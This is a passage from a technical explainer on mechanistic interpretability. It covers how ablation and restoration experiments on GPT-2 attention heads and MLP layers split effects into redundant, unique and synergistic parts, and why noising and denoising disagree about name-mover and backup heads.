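Signed atoms are no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative. Suppose "not" lowers the logit by 2, "bad" lowers it by 4, and "not bad" raises it by 1. The redundant effect is −2, the unique effect of "bad" is −2, "not" has no unique effect, and the synergistic effect is +5. These add up to the total effect of 1, but the synergistic effect is five times that total, so the atoms are no longer shares of it.

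A negative synergistic effect is also ambiguous. If two words lower the logit by 3 and 4 separately and by 4.5 together, their synergistic effect is −0.5 because together they lower it by 0.5 more than the stronger word does alone. Two words that raise the logit by 3 and 4 separately but by only 3.5 together also have a synergistic effect of −0.5, because together they raise it by 0.5 less than the stronger word does alone. Since synergistic atoms can be negative, the sum of some of them is no longer a lower bound on their total.

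Unsigned effects avoid these problems if each word can be either present or absent. The four versions of the "not bad" sentence then have logits of 0, −2, −4 and +1 relative to the opening, a range of 5. This range splits into atoms of 2 redundant, 2 unique to "bad" and 1 synergistic. All are nonnegative, but they no longer show whether the words raise or lower the rating.

### From words to components

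Jansma changed only the text that DistilBERT read and never overwrote an activation, so the experiment doesn't show how the model's heads or layers combine to produce its output. He proposes applying the decomposition to internal components in a single sentence on future work, also new in the later version. There he calls the computational graph of a large language model "a very natural setting" for the decomposition and points to a method that Anthropic researchers had developed for intervening on such a graph.

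Words are convenient because they are ready-made units, each is either present or absent, and every combination is text the model could receive in normal use. With internal components, a researcher has to choose the units, the prompts, the output and the values each unit may take.

Whole attention heads and MLP layers are the coarsest units in common use, yet even Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, has 364 of them (Khemais, 2026, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*). Finer units, such as learned features, are easier to interpret but far more numerous.

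Khemais's results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For each of five pairs of IOI prompts, which differed mainly in the names, a greedy search selected up to six components that together restored the right answer. One head appeared in all five circuits and another in four, but the other 16 components appeared in at most three. In three of the circuits, Khemais also measured the interaction between one head and one MLP layer, and it ranged from 7% to 33% of their separate effects combined. Averaging over prompts can therefore produce a mixture of circuits that the model doesn't use on any single prompt.

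Researchers also need to specify the output just as carefully. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which examines the numbers that language models prefer when any number would do, distinguishes a model's preferences over first digits, over complete answers, and over what follows a fixed first digit. A component could matter for one of these but not the others, and a decomposition divides up only the one the researcher measured.

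### Which values to allow

MACE compares all possible settings. That is easy for a logic gate, whose inputs are 0 or 1, but an activation is a list of real numbers. If the output were a plain sum, doubling a component's activation would double its effect, so the effect would have no maximum. In most transformers, a normalisation step before the logits limits the effect, but the maximum then lies where one component's activation is so large that the others barely affect the output. Many components could each get close to that limit alone, so the decomposition would show almost pure redundancy, whatever the model does in normal use.

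The researcher therefore has to choose a set of allowed values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a good example in its study of how a model tracks line length so that it can break lines in the right place. The researchers averaged the model's activations over all tokens at each character count. Then, at the end of a 42-character line, they subtracted the average for the actual count and added the average for a different one. Changing a six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change where the model broke the line. With a set of values like this, the maximum is the largest effect that a different character count could have.

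Researchers more commonly replace a component's value with its value from another prompt or with zero. In Khemais's simplified model, swapping in the value from another prompt measures how much the component's contribution differs between the prompts, while zeroing measures the size of its contribution on one prompt. A component that adds 6 to the logit difference on both prompts has no effect when swapped and an effect of 6 when zeroed. If it adds 2 on the first prompt and nothing on the second, swapping its first value into the second prompt has an effect of 2, while zeroing it on the second prompt has no effect.

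On the five circuits in Qwen, the two measures differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the right answer. The comparison doesn't separate two causes of this difference. Khemais swapped values into the corrupted prompt but zeroed components on the clean one, so the replacement values differed. Components that can substitute for each other would also produce a gap between restoring and removing, even with identical replacement values.

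The menu of replacement values also affects how much interaction can be found. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction hidden in a component's measured effect scales with the distance between its clean and replacement activations, and is negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two. A menu of values close to the normal ones therefore makes components look additive. More distant values reveal interactions but may put the model in states it never otherwise enters.

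### Activations that the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions create such states and whether they do any harm in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. To see how these states arise, suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with one activation at the far right edge and another at the top. Combining the horizontal position of the first with the vertical position of the second gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate occurs naturally. They proved that swapping coordinates is always safe only if every combination of natural values is also natural. Components that respond to the same prompt will rarely meet that condition.

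Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on models from the Llama family: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with its reconstruction from learned features, and swapping learned directions between prompts. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. For example, if later layers ignore the unnatural part of an activation, that part can't affect a claim about the output.

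The harmful cases involve what the researchers call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but become active under the intervention. They built a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, never the third. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to a class-B input, the network switched its answer to A, as expected. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the switch happened entirely through the third unit. The output seemed to confirm the researchers' hypothesis, even though the network never uses that unit for natural class-A inputs. In a decomposition, this would count as a genuine effect.

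Some of the damage can go unnoticed because it appears only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives answer A as long as a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above that, the answer changes to C, which the signal would not normally cause until it reached 1. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context.

### Keeping interventions close to normal activations

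Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by changing how researchers find the directions to swap. The usual method learns directions that make the model give the intended answer. They added a penalty for the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that encode the same information. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

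A modified version of the penalty, which applies only to the directions that matter for the output, reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 on artificial data with ten classes, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across these tests, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

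Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. They tested the modified penalty only in simple artificial settings and found no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Because the penalty works by shaping learned directions, it also doesn't help when a researcher replaces a head's whole output with a preset value.

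Screening can be used more widely. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, compares each replacement activation with the component's usual distribution. It flags an activation that lies more than 2 units away, on a scale adjusted for the component's normal variation. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the output, and harmless otherwise.

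That threshold looks too strict for large components. With 64 dimensions, the size of a head in GPT-2 small, a typical draw from a normal distribution is already about 8 units from the mean. A deeper problem for joint interventions is that the library checks each component separately. In the disc example, both coordinates would pass even though their combination is abnormal.

### Components that share a prompt

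The hidden-coin example carries over to a language model, with the prompt in place of the coin. Let U be a property of the prompt, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second, with each value equally common. When the model runs normally, component X₂ matches U and component X₁ is 1. The output Y equals X₁ if X₂ matches U, and 0 otherwise.

| Intervention | Y when U = 0 | Y when U = 1 | Average |
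|---|---|---|---|
| None, or X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ = 0, whatever X₂ is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ = 0, with or without X₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₂ = 1, with or without X₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

As with the coin, the synergistic atom is −0.5, because any constant value of X₂ is wrong for half the prompts. Setting X₂ to 0 or 1 gives the same average output, so X₂ seems to have no effect, even though changing it on any single prompt can make the output wrong.

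One remedy is to measure the effects and calculate the atoms separately for each prompt, then average the results. Another is to keep the averages but add a third option for each component, which is to leave it running normally.

| Method | Effect of X₁, of X₂, of both | Redundant | Unique to X₁ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants, averaged over prompts | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Constants, prompt by prompt | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
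| Constants or left running, averaged | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both remedies remove the negative atom, but they give different results for the rest. In the prompt-by-prompt version, the effect is entirely redundant, because someone who knows U can switch the output off through either component. The averaged version applies to someone who has to use the same intervention on every prompt.

Working prompt by prompt succeeds here only because the menu for X₂ includes the correct value for each prompt. In general, including a component's normal value in its menu is not enough. Suppose B copies A, the output is A + B, and both are normally 1. Setting A to 0 also makes B 0, so the output falls by 2. If B's menu contains only its normal value of 1 and a dataset average of 0.5, setting both components can lower the output by at most 1.5. The menu must also include 0, the value B takes when A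 is set to 0. For effects never to fall as a set grows, each component's menu must include every value it takes in response to allowed interventions on the others.

Allowing an intervention to leave some components running meets this condition automatically, because every intervention on a small set then also counts as an intervention on any larger set that contains it. This requires no extra runs, since the researcher has already measured the smaller sets. It also handles heads that oppose each other. Suppose removing one head lowers the logit difference by 3, removing another raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 1. A comparison with the intact model gives the pair an effect of 1, smaller than the first head's effect of 3. The full range of outcomes, from −3 to +2, gives the pair an effect of 5. This changes the meaning of a pair's effect, which becomes the largest difference between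 outcomes that anyone can produce by intervening on either component or on both.

Whether effects are averaged before or after decomposition matters even when no atom is negative. When effects are averaged first, an OR gate with evenly random inputs and a device that outputs the mean of its inputs both come out half redundant and half synergistic. Decomposing each case separately can distinguish them. The OR gate's effect is purely redundant when both inputs are 0, purely synergistic when both are 1, and otherwise unique to the input that is 1, while the averaging device's effect is half redundant and half synergistic in every case.

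None of this keeps the model in natural states. X₂ always matches U when the model runs normally, so a menu limited to natural combinations would allow only one value of X₂ on each prompt, and X₂ would have no measurable effect. To test whether the output depends on X₂, a researcher has to break that match and then check separately that the effect doesn't come from a hidden pathway.

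## Name-mover heads in GPT-2: removing components versus restoring them

To decompose an effect, a researcher has to choose prompts, an output, replacement values, and whether to remove components or restore them. The last choice determines which effects count as redundant. It makes a large difference for GPT-2's name movers, which researchers have measured both ways.

### One pair, two labels

Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer small enough to check by hand. Two attention heads, A and B, each write a constant, and the model applies an activation function to their sum, x. The function uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When each head writes 1, ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 only if both heads work, which makes an AND gate. With 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output is 1 if at least one head works, which makes an OR gate. With ReLU(x) and B writing 1.5, the contributions add,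 and Chen and colleagues call this an ADDER gate.

| Gate | Removing A, B, both | Interaction | Restoring A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 |

As with the earlier toy outputs, Jansma's minimum rule classifies an OR pair as synergistic under removal and redundant under restoration. A head and its backup are an OR pair, so they appear synergistic in a removal experiment.

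Switching from removing heads to restoring them flips the sign of the interaction for pairs, but not for groups of three. If any one of three heads is enough, only removing all three has an effect, so the three-way interaction is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the output requires all three, removing any one or more of them has an effect of 1, so the three-way interaction is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The three-way interaction is therefore the same for these two opposite mechanisms, and it is also 1 for both when heads are restored.

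The exact flip for pairs also requires that nothing else differs between the two starting points, which is true in the toy network. In GPT-2 small, the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt during removal and on the corrupted prompt during restoration. Researchers therefore can't calculate the effects of restoring two heads from the effects of removing them, and have to measure the restoration effects directly.

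### Two readings of one sign

Researchers disagree about what to call a joint effect that is larger than the sum of the individual effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) grouped GPT-2 small's heads by how well the directions one head writes in match the directions another reads from. One group of 30 heads contained the five heads that behaved most like induction heads. To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Wang removed a head by fixing its signal at its average.

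| Heads removed | Share of the copying gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| One previous-token head | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

The three separate parts add up to only 76.2%, and Wang calls this kind of surplus "the signature of redundancy".

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, used the opposite labels. They removed some attention heads, some MLP neurons, and then both from each of six language models trained for medicine. They call a joint effect "coupling" if it is larger than the sum of the separate effects and "redundancy" if it is smaller. In AlphaMed-8B, the separate effects were 5.557 and 2.071 but the joint effect was 5.822, which is 1.806 below their sum, so they call the heads and neurons redundant. They measured each model only once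 and did not interpret the smaller interactions in the other five.

Wang's label describes the mechanism, in which heads substitute for one another and most of the damage appears only when they are all removed. Shreyas and colleagues' label describes the effects, since removing the second set adds little once the first is gone. Jansma's atoms match the second usage if calculated from removal effects.

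The simplest convention is to use "redundant" and "synergistic" only for effects, always stating whether components were removed or restored, and to use other words for mechanisms. Components that can replace each other are substitutes, and components that need each other are dependent. An interaction refers to removal unless stated otherwise. If the separate effects are positive, a positive interaction suggests substitutes and a negative one suggests dependence.

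Even with a fixed convention, the sign of the interaction depends on how the researcher groups the components. In Wang's data, removing the previous-token head and the other 24 heads separately destroys a total of 15.4% of the gain, while removing them together destroys 72.9%, an interaction of +57.5 points. Removing the five induction heads and the remaining 25 separately destroys a total of 133.7%, while removing them together destroys 94.7%, an interaction of −39 points. The overall surplus of 18.5 points is the sum of these two interactions, so it hides both the large positive one, which suggests substitutes, and the large negative one, which suggests dependence. Dependence is plausible because induction heads use what previous-token heads write. But part of the −39 comes from a ceiling, since each set alone destroys well over half of the capability and removing both can hardly destroy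 more than all of it.

The sign also varies between models. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five strongest induction heads destroys 4.7% of the gain, removing the rest of their group destroys 75.4%, and removing the whole group destroys 93.4%. The whole group's effect is therefore 13.3 points larger than the sum of its parts, whereas the same split gave −39 in GPT-2 small.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

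Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between the two procedures with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. For a single head, the method compares four runs. Y(prompt, head) is the logit difference when the model runs on the prompt named by the first argument and the head takes its value from a run on the prompt named by the second.

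- NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)
- PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising measures the NIE, or natural indirect effect. Denoising measures the PIE, or pure indirect effect. INT is the interaction, and the definitions imply that

NIE = PIE + INT.

The two procedures give different results because information can always bypass a head. The residual stream carries earlier results past it, and the other heads in its layer work in parallel. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the bypass. Noising a head leaves the bypass clean, while denoising it leaves the bypass corrupted, and INT measures how much the head's effect depends on that difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every noising study has included INT in its results, although researchers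 usually interpret them as the head's own contribution.

INT is the interaction between the head and its bypass under restoration. It is positive if the head has a larger effect when the bypass is clean, which suggests dependence, and negative if the head has a smaller effect, which suggests that the two are substitutes. These signs are the reverse of those for removal because INT is defined under restoration.

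The four runs would also be enough to apply Jansma's decomposition to a head and its bypass in both directions, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not calculate the resulting atoms. The runs require a real corrupted prompt. An average activation comes from no particular prompt, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the clean value, and the PIE and INT are undefined. The original IOI study used average activations for its knockouts, so its removal results have no corresponding restoration results.

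### How large the interaction can be

The interaction grows with the distance between the clean and replacement activations, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the exact relation. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the logit difference. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature of Ψ),

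where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. For example, suppose the stream is a single number z, the output is z², and z is 0 on the corrupted prompt. The head adds 1 on the clean prompt and the bypass adds 3. The four outputs are 16 with both, 9 with the bypass alone, 1 with the head alone and 0 with neither, so INT is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. The formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative of z² is 2 and 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the output were a straight-line function of z, the interaction would be 0.

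The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts are nearly the same, and noising and denoising should then identify the same heads as important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking every head in each model by its average NIE and again by its average PIE. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
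|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

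In the greater-than task, the model should complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

The two kinds of IOI prompt also reveal different heads. Swapping the names still leaves one name repeated, so heads that detect repetition do much the same thing on the original and swapped prompts. Noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas noising with new names and no repetition ranks one of them, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5), second out of 144. Close agreement between noising and denoising may therefore mean only that the prompts are too similar to expose the interaction.

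The same problem affects tests of circuit-finding methods. Researchers often test these methods on Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from a known program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that INT was essentially zero everywhere in 99 of them. A method can do well on those 99 without handling components that substitute for or depend on one another.

### The name movers in both directions

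In their main study of GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted version in which no name repeats. The table lists average results for some heads, in points of logit difference.

| Head | Role | Restoring it (PIE) | Removing it (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
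| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest effect of any head when restored, but the effect of removing it is only about a ninth as large and ranks twelfth. Removing L9H6 raises the logit difference by 0.473, so in a noising study this name mover would appear to be one of the most harmful heads in the model. The four backups that behave most like name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under restoration to ranks 15–128 under removal.

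Restoration (denoising), in turn, misses heads that removal finds. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 under removal, but only L5H5 does under restoration, in 19th place. Restoring one of these heads on a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect, because the heads it works with are still responding to the corrupted prompt. Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit, so a researcher who uses only one will consistently miss heads with particular roles.

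These are averages over prompts, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean. So a head that looks like a substitute on average may not be one on a given prompt.

### From single heads to pairs

A head's INT measures its interaction with everything that bypasses it, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible. To do that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues expanded the effect of removing a set of components into single effects and interactions:

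effect of a set = sum of the NIEs + sum of the interactions among every two or more of its members.

For three heads, the formula includes three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. It is exact, but a group has almost as many interactions as it has subsets. Measuring them all is feasible for ten heads but not for the 26-head circuit, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured selected pairs and groups.

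Pairing each S-inhibition head with each of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name gives 36 pairs. All 36 have a negative interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier heads' output. The strongest interaction, −0.503, is between L5H5 and L8H6. If L5H5 mattered only through L8H6, removing both would have the same effect as removing L8H6 alone, and the interaction would be −1.082. The measured interaction is less than half that size, so L5H5 must also act through other heads.

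For the greater-than task, earlier researchers had described the first few MLP layers of GPT-2 small as a chain in which most layers rely on those before them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most pairs of these layers interact negatively, as expected in a chain, but that MLP2 interacts positively with both MLP1 and MLP3. Removing MLP1 lowers performance by 0.374, removing MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. The joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops because each layer partly compensates when only the other is removed.

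Jansma's minimum rule can be applied to both pairs, although nobody has published the result.

| Pair | Removing the first, the second, both | Redundant | Unique to the second | Synergistic | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 and L8H6 | 1.082, 1.214, 1.793 | 1.082 | 0.132 | 0.579 | −0.503 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | 0.374, 0.517, 1.107 | 0.374 | 0.143 | 0.590 | +0.216 |

The two pairs have almost identical synergistic atoms, even though the first pair is dependent and the second is a pair of partial substitutes. They differ in their redundant atoms, and this difference is clear from the interaction.

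### What takes over from the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then removed all three name movers and measured how the effects of other heads changed. All the backups responded except L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, whose interactions with the name movers are no larger than 0.02. The negative INT of these three heads suggests that they have substitutes, which must then be elsewhere in the model.

Other backup heads matter more once the name movers are removed. The effect of removing L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of removing L11H2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, which means L11H2 changes from harmful to helpful. This second change is easy to miss if only L9H9 is removed, because L11H2's interaction with L9H9 alone is 0.008, compared with 0.596 for its interaction with the three name movers together. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method builds on this kind of test by removing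 a known group first.

The largest change, however, is in the negative name mover L10H7, which is outside the backup group. It lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are removed. This swing of 1.52 exceeds the combined swings of all eight backups, about 1.06. The comparison is rough because separately measured swings needn't add up when several heads change at once. Still, it suggests that the model compensates for losing its name movers largely because L10H7 stops lowering the logit difference. This is close to Ahmad and colleagues' account of backups.

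L10H7 also shows why the sign of an interaction has to be interpreted alongside the single effects. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover all have positive interactions, but they are not substitutes. Removing L8H6 halves the harm done by L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62. An interaction is positive when a harmful effect shrinks as well as when a helpful effect grows.

### A larger set with a smaller effect

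The atoms of Jansma's decomposition are guaranteed to be nonnegative only if adding components to a set never reduces its effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a violation of this condition: removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Removing all the heads had a smaller effect than removing the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

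The other 118 heads account for the difference. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because without the circuit they push the model toward the wrong name. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52.

With the circuit and the remaining heads treated as two components, the minimum rule gives 1.44 points of redundant effect, 3.31 unique to the circuit, and a synergistic atom of 3.68 − 4.75, or about −1.1. The negative atom disappears if interventions on the pair may leave either part running. The largest joint effect is then 4.75, from removing the circuit alone, and the synergistic atom is 0. The atoms are now valid, but they no longer show that the other heads change from helping to harming. That change is still visible in the interaction and the two effects used to calculate it.

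The result also complicates two common measures of a circuit's quality. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the model's output with everything else removed. Here, the circuit falls short by 1.44 points, the loss from removing the other 118 heads. Completeness is whether the circuit contains everything that matters. The original IOI study tested this with a knockout comparison, but many later researchers, including Chen and colleagues, remove the circuit and treat greater damage as a sign of greater completeness. By that standard, the 26-head circuit would be more complete than the set of all 144 heads, which contains it.

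### Sorting connections into gates

Since each direction misses a different kind of component, running both and comparing the results should reveal how components combine. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a method that works on edges, the connections between components. Removing an edge changes what one component receives from another and leaves the sender's other connections alone. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then sort the edges:

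- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

The gates also explain why standard methods discard backups. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, since one is enough to produce the output. A search for this circuit therefore drops the other OR edges, which are the backups. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, since removing one is enough to break the gate.

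How much a search misses depends on its design. Chen and colleagues tested three methods on their toy network. ACDC tries removing edges one at a time and discards those that make little difference. In an OR gate, removing the first edge changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The second edge then becomes essential and is kept, so the order of the search determines which edge survives. EdgePruning, which learns how much of each edge to keep, also finds only one of the two, and which one depends on its random starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the others are in place, and finds neither.

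Chen and colleagues then applied the three methods to GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the greater-than task and a task about matching pronouns to nouns, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found in both directions did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were also more stable across 30 random seeds, as measured by the number of edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the noising circuits disagreed on 21.8 more edges than the combined ones with ACDC, 4.7 more with EAP and 89.6 more with EdgePruning. One would expect this if noising picks arbitrarily among substitutes. Faithfulness hardly improved, and they acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that the combined circuits are better.

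The gates also fit the roles that earlier work assigned to the IOI heads. AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles. For instance, an induction head needs input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

However, the three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, which seems to contradict L9H9's large negative INT. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues cut edges, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced whole heads. Cutting the edge from L9H9 to the output doesn't change the input that later heads receive from L9H9, so it doesn't change their behavior. Replacing the whole head does change that input, and the outputs of heads such as L10H7 change as a result. A head can therefore have substitutes when it is replaced whole,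 even if its effect is additive when only its edge to the output is cut.

### The problem of matching thresholds

Every search needs a cutoff for how large an effect must be. Heads' effects vary continuously, but the sorting rule puts heads into three classes, so a head's label can depend on the cutoff. L9H9 has an effect of 2.575 when restored (denoising) and 0.294 when removed. With a cutoff of 0.2 in both directions, both searches find it, so it counts as ADDER. With a cutoff of 0.5, only denoising finds it, so it counts as OR. The S-inhibition head L8H10 has an effect of 0.254 when restored and 0.960 when removed, so the same change in cutoff moves it from ADDER to AND.

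Using different cutoffs for the two directions causes further errors. If denoising is stricter than noising, it misses some ADDER edges, and the rule labels them AND. If denoising is more lenient, the rule labels some ADDER edges OR. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. They scored the errors by checking whether removing two edges from a supposed gate had the effect expected for that gate type. The scores were acceptable when the two circuits had about the same number of edges, so they used equal sizes throughout.

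If two circuits are the same size, the number of edges found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second. The rule will then produce as many AND edges as OR edges regardless of the model, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. They found nearly equal numbers of all three types with ACDC, but far fewer OR edges with EAP and EdgePruning. None of these counts can establish how common substitutes are in GPT-2.

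Comparing the effects of removing and restoring a head can also fail to show that it takes over when others are removed. The backup L11H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.361 when restored and by 0.359 when present in the intact model, so its INT is almost zero and it looks purely additive. It helps only when the name movers are missing and the rest of the model is still running on the clean prompt. Neither test, applied to one head at a time, creates these conditions, so finding heads like L11H2 requires removing sets of components.

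## Ten heads in GPT-2: measuring every combination

A researcher who doesn't know which heads mask a backup like L11H2 has to try combinations until one reveals it. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of keeping or ablating ten heads from the IOI circuit. Of all published experiments, this one comes closest to applying Jansma's decomposition inside a language model, but it summarises the measurements differently.

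### A profile for each component

Aghilar and colleagues start from a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does. L(set) is the loss when the components in the set work normally and every other component under study has a replacement value. The gain from a component is the amount by which adding it lowers the loss:

gain(component | context) = L(context) − L(context plus the component).

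The context is the set of components that already work. With ten components, each has 512 possible contexts, from none of the other nine to all of them. Three numbers summarise a component's gains:

- U (unique) is its smallest gain in any context.
- R (redundant) is its gain in the empty context minus U.
- S (synergistic) is its largest gain minus its gain in the empty context.

Suppose a model earns 2 points if A or B works, and 3 more if A and C both work. The loss is 5 minus the points it earns.

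| Working components | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 5 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 3 |
| All three | 0 |

| Component | Gain alone | Gain in other contexts | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 with B, 5 with C, 3 with both | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 with A, 2 with C, 0 with both | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 with A, 0 with B, 3 with both | 0 | 0 | 3 |

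The idea comes from Hi-Fi, which Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues developed for the input features of a dataset in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024). They train a new regression model on each set of features and compare prediction errors. In simulated data from a particle detector, speed and momentum were synergistic for telling protons from pions, probably because the two together determine a particle's mass. Retraining shows what a new model could learn from a set of features. Aghilar and colleagues wanted to know what an existing model uses, so their version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, keeps one model fixed and replaces values inside it.

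### How the profile differs from Jansma's atoms

For the three-component example, Jansma's minimum rule gives two nonzero atoms, one of 2 points that A and B can each produce alone and one of 3 points that require A and C together. These atoms identify the partners and sum to the total of 5. The three profiles sum to 10 because they count each shared effect once for every component involved. A's profile also doesn't show that B is its substitute and C its necessary partner, although the measurements contain this information, since A's gain is smallest with B and largest with C. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues report which features produce each extreme, but the per-head tables of Aghilar and colleagues omit this.

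The profile handles additive contributions better than the minimum rule. If two heads each add 2 points regardless of the other, their gains are the same in every context, so both have U = 2 and no redundancy or synergy. For information from two sources, Van Santen and colleagues proved that Hi-Fi always sets redundancy to its lower limit, whereas the minimum rule sets it to the upper limit. With three or more sources, Hi-Fi no longer divides up a total. Its R and S are then lower bounds on redundancy and synergy, and its U is an upper bound on unique information.

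Those bounds don't apply to a model's loss, because adding a head can make the model's output worse, whereas learning another fact never reduces the information a person has. U can therefore be negative, and Aghilar and colleagues keep the negative values as a sign that a component is harmful in some context.

### What the ten heads do

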